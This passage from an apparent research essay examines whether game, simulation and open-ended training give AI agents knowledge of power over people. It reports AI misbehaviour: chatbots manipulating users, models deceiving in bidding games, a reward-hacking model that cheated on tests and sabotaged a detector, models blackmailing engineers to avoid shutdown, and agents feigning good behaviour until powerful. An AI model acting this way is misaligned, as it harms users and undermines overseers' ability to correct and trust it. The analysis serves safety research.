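Tests with real customers have been less dramatic. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real businesses, each with $1,000. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money, and they had made 12 sales in total. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the rules banned cold outreach, so the models had few chances to influence anyone who hadn't come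 to them.

### Three explanations

The manipulative chatbots could have learned a model of people from their training. They would then predict how a particular user will react to each possible reply and choose a reply based on that prediction. They could instead have learned a shallow response that happened to earn reward, such as approving of everything when the notes contain certain words. Or pretraining could already have taught them which users flattery works on, and the reward only made them act on it.

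The speed of learning suggests that the model's knowledge of human weakness came from pretraining. With Williams and colleagues' default settings, each round sampled 160 conversations per environment and kept ten good and ten bad examples. A few rounds of this could hardly teach a network much about human weakness from scratch, but could easily shift a model towards replies it could already write.

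Models also deceive without any such reward. In the baseline tests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), language models bidding against each other deceived in over 84% of cases before they had any chance to improve themselves. Explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5's bids more deceptive but didn't help it win. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) includes a training experiment that rewards either the outcome a company prefers or the honest one. Before that training, a judge model flagged lies in about 30% of attempts.

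The chatbots could still be choosing their targets by responding to superficial cues. A model might encode a great deal of information about lonely or dependent people, yet a few words in the notes might determine when it flatters. Targeting worked without the word "gullible", which rules out the simplest version of this explanation, but other words could serve as cues.

The claim that the training itself taught a new model of people has the least evidence. El and Zou's second method probably taught something like this, because it rewarded accurate predictions of an audience's thoughts, but the benefit was small.

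### Experiments that would separate them

The most informative control would be to give the same training to a network that had never seen human text. If this network had to write its own replies, it would produce random characters and never earn a good rating. Researchers could let it and the chatbot read the same notes on each user and choose between a few prepared replies. The network without pretraining would have to learn what the words in the notes mean from the ratings alone.

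The researchers could also test each network before training by asking it to pick the reply that each user would rate highest. After training, they could test it by combining familiar facts about a user in a new way that reverses the usual reaction. For example, a dependent user might normally enjoy approval but resent it after losing money on the chatbot's advice.

| Test | If training taught a model of people | If it taught a shallow response | If pretraining supplied the knowledge |
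|---|---|---|---|
| Choose replies before training | Poor choices | Poor choices | Good choices by the pretrained network only |
| Train without human text | The network learns to target users | The network learns to target users | The network learns much more slowly, or not at all |
| Reverse a familiar reaction | The network changes its reply | The network keeps flattering | The pretrained network changes its reply |

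The explanations are also compatible, so the size of each difference would matter. A third network, pretrained on text without passages about persuasion and manipulation, could show whether that particular knowledge is needed or a general command of language is enough.

Researchers should also repeat the training with the ratings shuffled between conversations, to test whether the extra training itself makes conduct worse, perhaps by weakening the model's earlier safety training. In El and Zou's results, Qwen's win rate in sales rose by only 0.08 percentage points with the simpler method, but the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. The extra misrepresentation was apparently not winning many customers. If conduct also got worse with shuffled ratings, the model need not have learned anything about influencing people.

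## Transfer of strategy from simulated worlds to the real one

El and Zou, unusually, tested whether a model trained on simulated customers could also win over real ones. It could, but it had already been trained on a great deal of text about people. An agent that learned from scratch would lack that preparation. Premise 4 requires that what an agent learns about power in its training world also hold for real people, and how plausible that is depends on exactly what is supposed to transfer.

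### What the two worlds must share

| What carries over | Example | What the two settings must share |
|---|---|---|
| Movement and perception | Gripping a box, recognising a door | Similar physics, bodies and images |
| General habits | Exploring before committing, comparing options, planning several steps ahead | Problems with a similar structure, such as hidden facts that the agent can discover |
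| Strategic knowledge about people | Expecting a clerk to report a bribe | People with similar motives, beliefs and institutions |

The transfer of one ability is weak evidence that others will transfer. SIMA 2 can follow instructions in photorealistic generated worlds, which mainly shows that its perception and movement carry over. Training in hide-and-seek seems to have improved agents' memory and navigation but not their ability to build a shelter around a cylinder. Neither result gives much reason to expect that an agent would correctly predict what a real person, such as a clerk, will do.

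### The robot hand

The best-known success in moving from simulation to reality is OpenAI's robot hand, described in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019). The researchers trained a neural network entirely in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube, then used it to control a real five-fingered hand. No simulator matches a real hand exactly, so they used domain randomisation, training the network in many versions of the simulation with different settings, such as friction or the size of the cube. A network that works in all of these versions has a good chance of working on the real hand too.

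"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" describes a training method that automatically widened the range of simulation settings. For example, if friction starts at exactly 1.0, the program widens the range to between 0.9 and 1.1 once the network does well, then tests the network at the edges. The range grows again if the network does well at an edge and shrinks if it does badly. The network also had a memory, so it could adjust its movements as it found out how a particular hand behaved. The real hand solved the hardest scrambles about 20% of the time and easier ones about 60% of the time.

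Only movement and perception had to transfer from simulation to the real world, because an ordinary solving program chose which face of the Rubik's Cube to turn, and the cube's rules are the same in both.

Randomising physics works because engineers know roughly which equations govern a robot hand and are unsure mainly about the values of the parameters. Nobody has equations like that for a customs office. A designer could vary the clerk's alertness, his salary and the size of the fines, and the real office might still differ from every simulated version because merchants there can appeal to a newspaper, which the designer didn't think to include. Unlike a cube in a robot's hand, people also change their behaviour when someone exploits them.

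Engineers can let a robot drop a cube hundreds of times while they look for the problem, but an agent that misjudges how a government will react may not be able to try again.

### A bargaining policy meets people

Suppose an agent has to propose how to split ten coins with an opponent. If the opponent refuses, neither gets anything. In training, every opponent accepts any positive offer, so the agent learns to offer one coin and keep nine. It then meets people who tend to refuse unfair offers. With invented acceptance rates, its average gain would be:

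| Coins offered | Chance that a person accepts | Agent's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 70% | 4.9 |
| 4 | 90% | 5.4 |
| 5 | 100% | 5.0 |

The agent expects nine coins per game but gets 0.9. Training it with different numbers of coins or different-looking opponents wouldn't have helped, because the smallest positive offer would still have been best in every training game.

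Randomising the smallest offer that training opponents accept would have helped a lot. Suppose each opponent has a hidden minimum of between one and five coins, all equally likely. An offer of x coins (up to five) then succeeds with probability x/5, and the agent's average gain, x(10 − x)/5, is highest at five coins. An agent that offers five gets 5.0 from the people in the table, close to the best possible 5.4. But the designers could choose to vary the minimum only if they already knew that people reject unfair offers.

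A fixed minimum may also be the wrong way to model a person. Over repeated rounds with one opponent, an agent can find a fixed minimum by offering one coin and raising the offer by one after each refusal. But suppose a real person starts with a minimum of three and raises it by one after every insulting offer. The agent's offers of 1, 2, 3 and so on stay two coins below her minimum of 3, 4, 5 and so on, so the agent never makes a profitable deal.

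Some strategies are less fragile. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without human games and still beat human champions. In a two-sided contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy with no exploitable weakness is safe against any opponent, human or not. Bargaining has no such guarantee, because both sides can lose when one misjudges the other. Much of the power people have over each other depends on this kind of bargaining, so beating human players in competitive games gives only limited support for premise 4.

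### From games to mathematics

Much more evidence exists about general habits, most of it from language models trained on games and then tested on mathematics and reasoning.

*SPIRAL* used noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker with a few cards, and a trading game. The model earned reward only for the result of each game. The average scores on eight tests were:

| Model | Before | After imitating 25,000 expert games | After self-play on three games |
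|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The team also had a language model look for habits in the written reasoning. Late in training, case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, presumably because few mathematics problems involve a bet. This fits the idea that a habit carries over when the new problem has a structure that suits it.

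*Stratagem* later reran the method on Qwen3-4B-Base with the official code and found smaller gains. The average score on the same eight tests rose from 33.1 to 37.5, a gain of 4.4 points instead of 10.5. About half of the 4.4-point gain comes from one test, Minerva Math. On AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, the score fell from 50% to 45%, a difference of two problems. The rerun was a baseline for a competing method, not a dedicated replication, so it reduces confidence in the size of the effect more than in its existence.

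*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) makes a better case for transfer. It trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning on 100 games that display their boards as grids of text symbols. The trained model scored 63.5% on a separate collection of reasoning problems, higher than the original model and versions trained on mathematics or programming. Games can therefore be more useful training than either subject, at least for some kinds of problem.

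In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) took networks that had learned four board games by self-play, turned their analyses of positions into written reasoning, and trained language models on it. Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. When the team replaced the networks' analyses with moves from a simple rule-following program, the average still reached 33.9, so more than three quarters of the gain didn't require the strategy the networks had learned.

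Models that got better at games didn't reliably get better at mathematics. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-8B went from winning 54% of unfamiliar games to 63%, but its mathematics average rose only from 74.9 to 75.0. Llama-3.1-8B also won slightly more games, but its mathematics score fell from 19.5 to 19.2.

Li and colleagues, whose GameSmith experiments added many new games to the original three, found a similar dependence on the model. For Mistral-Nemo, imitating a stronger model's play on the three original games changed the average score from 43.1 to 42.7, and self-play then brought it to 42.9. The wider set of games raised it to 47.9 before self-play, while reasoning problems unrelated to games raised it to 53.7. Variety helped Qwen3-4B-Base. With the number of recorded games held constant, it averaged 59.1 after training on four families of games and 63.5 after training on 23. For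 that model, the new games improved on the old ones mainly in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute this to the arithmetic in many of the new betting and trading games, which the old games don't require, and if they are right, some of this transfer is practice at arithmetic.

### What else could raise the scores

A model can get a higher score without giving better answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) examines models that improved on general multiple-choice tests after training on mathematics. The original model might state the correct answer in a sentence, while the trained model puts the same answer in a marked box. A marking program that looks only in the box gives credit only to the trained model. On one test, the measured gain was 30.6 points with such a program and 9.8 points with one that could read both forms. Format accounted for 82% of the reported gain across four pairs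 of small models, but almost none of it in a larger pair that had trained differently.

Lyu didn't study game training, but the same thing could happen there, since the games in *Stratagem* and GameSmith also require moves in a box. It can't be the whole explanation. When Li and colleagues kept the boxed moves and removed the reasoning, Qwen3-4B-Base's average fell from 45.5 to 28.8. (That version also taught the model to answer without thinking, so it isn't a clean test of format.)

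Some models also improve after almost any further training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 55% of the problems, compared with 4% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that random rewards helped the Qwen model but not Llama.

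In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo-2 model trained on strings of random tokens, each with an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, and a coin toss decided its rewards. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The training contained no mathematics, so it must have made an existing ability easier to use. *SPIRAL*'s gains are probably not all of this kind, because its model's performance collapsed when it trained against an opponent that moved at random.

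Mathematics tests don't measure knowledge of people, so the most relevant result in *SPIRAL* is from Truth and Deception, an unfamiliar game in which one player tries to mislead the other. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the original model won 49.6% of games, and a version trained only on a trading game won 82.8%. However, a version trained only on noughts and crosses won 79.9%, and an ordinary instruction-following version won 75.5% without any of this training. Practice at trading therefore seems to have contributed very little, and most of the improvement may have come from following the rules and reasoning more carefully.

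### Chess lessons

Psychologists have studied a similar kind of transfer in children, from chess to schoolwork. Sala and Gobet, in *Beyond the 64 Squares*, combined 24 studies covering 5,221 participants. On average, chess lessons improved mathematics scores by 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move a typical child from the 50th percentile to about the 65th. The benefit for reading was smaller.

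Most of these studies didn't give the comparison group another new activity, so the benefit could have come from the novelty or from an enthusiastic teacher. Sala and Gobet (2017) therefore ran two experiments, described in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, in which some children learned chess and others learned draughts or Go. They found no significant advantage for chess. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports the same pattern for chess, music and memory training, with smaller effects in better-designed studies. In *Checking the academic selection argument*, Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues (2017) found that chess players score higher than other people on tests of cognitive skill, but this may be because people with those skills are more likely to take up chess.

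The comparison with language models is imperfect because a child who learns chess already has years of practice at reasoning about other things, whereas a model fresh from pretraining may have had little practice at solving problems step by step and so may have more to gain. Still, the example of chess is a reason not to assume that playing a strategic game makes a player better at strategy elsewhere.

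### Skills and dispositions

Training can also change what a model tends to do without making it more capable. These tendencies sometimes transfer much further than skills do.

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported an experiment with programming environments that the company had used to train real models. They first gave a model information about ways to cheat, such as making a program's tests report success when the program didn't work. The model learned to cheat during training, then behaved badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users and gave misleading accounts of its goals. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

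The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that said cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but most of its bad behaviour elsewhere disappeared. It took much the same actions in the environment, so the difference must have come from what it associated with them. It presumably learned from human writing that someone who cheats against instructions is likely to be untrustworthy in other ways.

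Good behaviour learned in training also transfers unevenly to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested Claude on fictional dilemmas like those in which models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training Claude on very similar dilemmas improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though those situations were quite different from the test's. Training it on documents about its principles, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced misbehaviour by more than a factor of three.

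In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first trained on different documents about their intended behaviour.

The models did not need any of this training to learn how power works, which fits the rival account. To blackmail an engineer, a model must recognize that it can use his secret to influence the shutdown he controls, and it can learn this from human writing.

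### Does play or pretraining make the connection?

Premise 4 has very little support for an agent that learned entirely from scratch. Training with randomised physics can prepare such an agent to control a real robot hand, and self-play can prepare it to face human opponents in a competitive game. But no experiment covered here shows such an agent using what it learned about simulated people to gain influence over real ones outside a game. The bargaining example suggests why this would be hard, since the agent can be confidently wrong about any human reaction that its designers left out of the simulation.

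A defender of the premise could reply that pretrained models close the gap because they can recognise a real situation as a version of a game. Suppose a model has played thousands of bargaining games against opponents with hidden minimums, and later negotiates with a supplier. It knows from pretraining that a supplier also has a lowest acceptable price, so it can use the methods it practised in the games to find that price. Pretraining alone might not have been enough, just as the unmodified Gemini models knew a lot about the world but did badly in SIMA 2's games. The *GlyphBench* result, the benefits of more varied games, and the spread of case-by-case reasoning from poker to mathematics all support this view.

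The opposing argument is that the model in this example can connect suppliers with its old opponents only because human writing has taught it what suppliers are and how the two are alike. Similar game training helped Qwen models a great deal and Llama and Mistral models very little, so the benefit depends heavily on what the model has already learned. Building useful games may also depend on human writing. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write its own training environments and found that basing them on documents from a pretraining corpus was critical to success.

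The best argument for this side is that a game can't teach a model how the real world differs from it. If every opponent in training accepts an offer of one coin, the model won't learn from playing that people resent such a low offer. It has to learn that from another source, which for a pretrained model would be mostly text.

So play can plausibly build habits that help a model use what it has learned about people, while pretraining supplies most of that knowledge and the ability to recognize where it applies. Premise 4 is fairly plausible for a pretrained model, but mainly for the reason given in the rival account.

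Researchers could test this with the ten coins by training a pretrained model against opponents who accept every offer, then telling it that the next opponent is a person. An offer of four or five coins would suggest that what the model learned in pretraining still guided its choice. If it offered one coin, while a copy without the game training offered five, the training would have made it worse at dealing with people.

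## Whether more open-ended training leads toward strategic awareness

Some researchers hope to train agents in far richer worlds than any described so far. They expect this training to produce general intelligence, and a generally intelligent agent could presumably work out how power is useful. Others think very few worlds would produce general intelligence.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

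Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasts two ways of building AI at least as smart as people. In the manual approach, researchers invent the components of an intelligent machine one at a time and then combine them. In the other, an "AI-generating algorithm" learns as much as possible for itself, including the network's structure, its learning method and its training environments. Clune thought this approach somewhat more likely to succeed first, and considered the environments the hardest part.

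His main evidence is evolution, a simple process that produced human minds. He thinks self-play hasn't repeated this because everything except the agents stays the same. An agent that plays virtual football against itself may become a superb footballer, but it will never learn to drive or write poetry.

Clune therefore wants a program to invent the environments too. He suggests rewarding the program for environments where agents make progress, and where agents from earlier environments learn faster than beginners. If agents that have practised in mazes learn to run a warehouse in two hours, while beginners take ten, the warehouse is worth keeping because it builds on the mazes. This rule could support premise 1, but it would reward a series of ever harder machines as much as a series of ever harder negotiations. Clune leaves open how to keep the environments relevant to our world.

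But he answers the problem of transfer by arguing that a general AI would learn efficiently, so it could learn about the real world after it got there. If so, the agent wouldn't need premise 4, only the ability to form a model of people quickly. This is a good reply to the bargaining example, since an agent that keeps offering one coin would soon find out that people refuse. It works less well for shutdown, because an agent that resists clumsily may not get another attempt. The agent could read about people first, but then its knowledge would come from human writing, as the rival account says.

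### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want agents to learn mainly from the real world. They argue that AI is running out of human data that could still improve it, so agents will have to generate their own data by acting.

Such an agent would have a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years. It would operate computers and laboratory equipment and be rewarded for measured results, such as a student's exam marks or a company's profit. Today's chatbots often learn instead from an expert's opinion of an answer that no one has yet acted on. The agent would also plan with a world model. In one example, a health assistant predicts how recommending a gym would affect a user's heart rate, sleep and future conversations with it.

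Premise 4 would be much easier to satisfy here because the agent would train among real people. The other premises would also have better support than in any of the games. The real world keeps changing, profit often depends on other people's decisions, and the agent's model would already include its user. The agent would also get plenty of practice at influencing people, which XLand's agents lacked.

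They wouldn't necessarily start from nothing, however. Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more through experience. We can't infer from these figures how far the system would have got without the human proofs.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, may provide a cleaner test. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, announced in April that it was backing the company. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by two of the company's investors, Huang and Lin, describes a planned agent that learns without pretraining or imitation, in "a world built to teach it". If such an agent came to understand money or shutdown, that would be strong evidence for the four-premise argument. But if the world's designers had included money and off-switches, they would already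 have made some of the important choices.

### Easy paths and hard paths

In 2020, Richard Ngo asked how common it is for an environment to be suited to developing general intelligence. On the "easy paths" hypothesis, many environments strongly favour general intelligence, and ordinary training in them can produce it. On the "hard paths" hypothesis, such environments are rare, and most agents get stuck with narrow skills.

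An environment can fail to produce general intelligence in two ways. In some, such as noughts and crosses, a general intelligence has no advantage over a simple program. In others it would have a large advantage, but the first steps towards it bring no benefit. Language illustrates this second problem, because the first speaker gains nothing without a listener who understands.

Ngo takes the hard paths hypothesis seriously because researchers have often overestimated what a task requires. Chess, Go and StarCraft all turned out not to require general intelligence. The existence of humans shows that at least one environment produced general intelligence, but not that such environments are common, since in the others nobody would be around to ask the question. Ngo also imagines giving other animals as many neurons as humans have, without the extra weight or energy use. He expects that most species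 still wouldn't discover scientific laws within 100 million years because, for example, many live alone or can't handle complex tools.

A commenter on Ngo's post argued that compute and algorithms are the real limits. The commenter said that a lack of good simulators hadn't held back progress on Go, that researchers still had plenty of games they couldn't solve, and that GPT-3's developers had more text than they used. Ngo answered that better environments might still speed up progress, and asked whether researchers with algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much compute would know what to train on. But he agreed that GPT-3 had made him think environments mattered less than he had believed.

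The success of language models since then supports that concession, since training on human text turned out to be a fairly easy way to produce broad abilities. It is probably an even easier way to produce knowledge of power. A training environment without people could easily produce general intelligence and still teach an agent nothing about managers or governments.

### Four things that can grow

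"More open-ended training" can mean more compute, tasks, agents or human content, and these support different premises.

| What grows | Premises it strengthens | Premises it leaves mostly untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3, and 1 while the world still has something to teach | 2 and 4 |
| Number of tasks | 1, and 3 if the new tasks defeat old habits | 2 and 4, unless the new tasks involve people |
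| Number of agents | 1 and 3, and 2 if agents count as people | 4 |
| Human content | 4, and 2 if training rewards influence over the people in it | 1, unless live people keep responding |

**Compute** allows larger networks and longer training. The Adaptive Agent's larger networks generally adapted better, and the hide-and-seek agents needed large batches of data to reach the later stages. But compute doesn't add anything to the environment, so two agents that already play noughts and crosses perfectly will keep drawing however much longer they train.

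Having more tasks makes it harder for an agent to succeed by memorising, but whether the agent learns about people depends on how often the generator produces tasks that involve them. If one task in 10,000 requires persuading somebody and the agent plays three million tasks, it will meet about 300 such tasks, whether the generator can produce a billion tasks or a trillion. A filter that removes tasks the agent can't yet do might cut that number to zero.

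Agents in a larger population can keep challenging one another, but the benefit depends on how different they are. A thousand copies of one policy may be no harder to predict than a single copy. Even a varied population could have customs quite unlike human ones.

**Human content** includes text, recordings and live people. Text can teach a model how an engineer might respond to a machine that resists shutdown, which no amount of training on coloured shapes can do. But a fixed collection of text eventually stops providing anything new, which is why Hughes and colleagues don't count today's pretrained models as open-ended. Live people keep adapting, so they can also support premise 1.

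The four also interact. More compute and more varied tasks give a pretrained model more practice at using what it learned from text. In an agent trained without human content, the same increases would mainly produce a better learner, which might still have learned nothing about humans.

### The market in training environments

Developers now train language models in environments that simulate ordinary computer work. A software environment might contain a faulty program, an instruction to fix it, and tests that check the result. An office environment might contain a mailbox and a spreadsheet, and a web environment a working copy of an online shop.

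Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) estimates what such environments might be worth to developers. A twentieth of a leading company's annual spending could be $1 billion, enough to buy 100,000 environments at $10,000 each, or ten million at $100, roughly the cost of an hour of a software engineer's time. Training on one hard software task might take 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, for a computing cost of $10 to $1,000. Spending a similar amount on the environment seems reasonable, especially as developers can reuse it.

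Redwood Research nevertheless doubts that better environments will make AI progress faster than its existing trend, because companies were already improving their environments in 2024 and 2025 and the trend includes those benefits. One counterargument is that companies had barely started. Redwood replies that any extra effort would be diverted from other work that was probably almost as valuable. A second counterargument is that models will soon build their own environments. Redwood expected this to help gradually, with no sudden threshold. By 2026, the SPADE system already had a language model writing environments for its own training.

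This argument is persuasive about the speed of progress, but strategic awareness depends more on what the environments contain. A steady supply of simulated workplaces with suspicious customers could support premise 2 more than a sudden improvement in programming tasks would.

Programming tasks are still relevant because they can include computing power, which was missing from all five worlds in the earlier comparison. A model that finishes more work on a faster machine could learn something about Carlsmith's first question from experience. It may also encounter locked accounts and programs that stop long jobs. But an automatic test gives the same result however the model treats its colleagues, so the model learns little about the people who grant access.

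### Does usefulness bring people in?

A developer could try to avoid human content, but customers mostly want help with human affairs. An agent that schedules meetings, for example, has to know that people resent losing their lunch break. Clune suggests giving an environment generator access to the internet, partly because the resulting AI should be better at solving our problems and communicating with us. Hughes and colleagues also want pretrained models to steer open-ended search towards discoveries that matter to people.

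Silver and Sutton's proposal also relies on people, despite its emphasis on experience. A user might ask to get fitter, and a neural network would turn that goal into a reward based on measurements such as heart rate and steps. The user's satisfaction would then help correct the reward. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that humans are part of that experience.

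The pull is weaker in mathematics or materials science, where a proof checker or a measurement can supply the reward. The training data also need not resemble anything people produce. Clune describes networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits from artificial images that no person could read, four times faster than from real examples. But the program that made those images improved them by testing the networks on real handwriting, so people still determined what the networks learned.

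Most general-purpose assistants therefore probably need human content to be useful. A specialised scientific system could do without much of it, so its developers could choose how much it learns about people.

### Safety proposals and their costs

Ngo's *Multi-agent safety* (2020) starts from the worry that long training in a competitive world will give agents lasting motivations, such as gathering resources. Brief further training as a company's chief executive might not remove them. The agent could give up its old goal, or conclude that the best way to get resources is to behave well until it has more power. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it requires only one extra inference.

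He proposes teaching obedience inside the simulated world. Humans or their avatars would give the agents instructions, with large rewards for following them and large penalties for refusing. The instructions would often conflict with the agents' existing goals, so that obedience would be the only consistent way to earn reward.

Readers objected that agents told to jump might leap off cliffs to stay in the air longer. They also objected that agents might obey only because disobedience threatens their survival. Ngo agreed that this was a concern, but hoped that starting obedience training early would help.

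The proposal has another drawback for anyone hoping to limit strategic awareness. A world full of humans who can reward and punish the agent contains much of what the agent needs to learn about power over people. The agent might become more obedient but also much better informed about who controls it.

The researcher Oliver Sourbut examines how a curriculum might weaken unwanted motivations. A designer could pair each task with its opposite, so that agents sometimes build towers and sometimes dismantle them. This would stop agents from valuing towers for their own sake. But tools and teamwork help with either task, so training would still reinforce a desire for both. Sourbut also discusses worlds where one agent knows the task and another follows its instructions. The follower would learn to cooperate, but perhaps with anyone who gives instructions rather than with humans in particular.

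Ngo has also considered making coordination less valuable during training. *AGIs as collectives* observes that a cooperating group would be more capable than any of its members. Discouraging communication between agents could limit that advantage. This could have a serious drawback, because Ngo's *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021) credits cooperation with the development of language and the accumulation of human knowledge.

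Ngo also suggests starting training in a competitive world and later moving the agent to simpler tasks, ending with answering questions. He guesses that safer kinds of training are hard mainly as a starting point, so an already capable agent could continue learning there without much loss. But the agent might keep its earlier motivations, and to remove them researchers would have to find the parts of the network responsible. Developers of language models usually do the opposite, starting with text and then adding tasks that require action.

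Hughes and colleagues want people to understand and direct what open-ended systems produce. They suggest designing the systems to explain their discoveries or teach human observers. This would serve open-endedness as well as safety, because a system is open-ended for people only while they can learn from it. But the explanations would have to keep up with increasingly complex discoveries, and nobody yet knows how to steer such a system effectively without ending its open-endedness.

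According to *Eight claims*, Adrien Ecoffet, Clune and Joel Lehman argued in 2020 that in open-ended environments an agent's incentives depend on its reward in complex and unpredictable ways. A designer who writes a careful reward may still not know what behaviour it encourages. Clune gives the example of a world modelled on the harshest side of evolution, which might reward deception and violence because they help agents survive. Removing the competition from such a world would be safer but might slow progress, so a less cautious developer could keep it.

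Silver and Sutton hope that agents will notice when they are worrying people and change their behaviour, and that user feedback will correct a bad reward before it does serious harm. Both could help, but an agent that can predict what will alarm people can also learn to hide it. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to manipulate the users whose ratings trained them. Silver and Sutton also warn that long-running autonomous agents give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

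### Leaving people out

The most direct precaution would be to keep people, and anything that behaves like them, out of the training worlds, but the same experience also teaches useful skills. An agent that has never dealt with a suspicious customer may be bad at reassuring one as well as deceiving one. When Anthropic left business training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the model behaved better in Vending-Bench but earned less, although other changes may have contributed.

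Some of the lost skills could matter for safety. *Eight claims* suggests that competition between humans produced deception and the desire for power, and one reader replied that honesty arose among humans too. Another reader objected that honesty developed because groups benefited from it, and that an AI dealing only with humans wouldn't face the same pressure. If so, an agent trained in a world with people in it could learn either honesty or deception, depending on whether liars lose their partners.

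The precaution would also achieve much less for a pretrained model than for an agent that learns from scratch, because the pretrained model would still have the knowledge it gained from reading, even without the practice. To remove that knowledge, a developer would have to leave a large share of history, fiction and news out of the pretraining data, and the resulting model would probably struggle with ordinary social tasks such as writing a tactful email.
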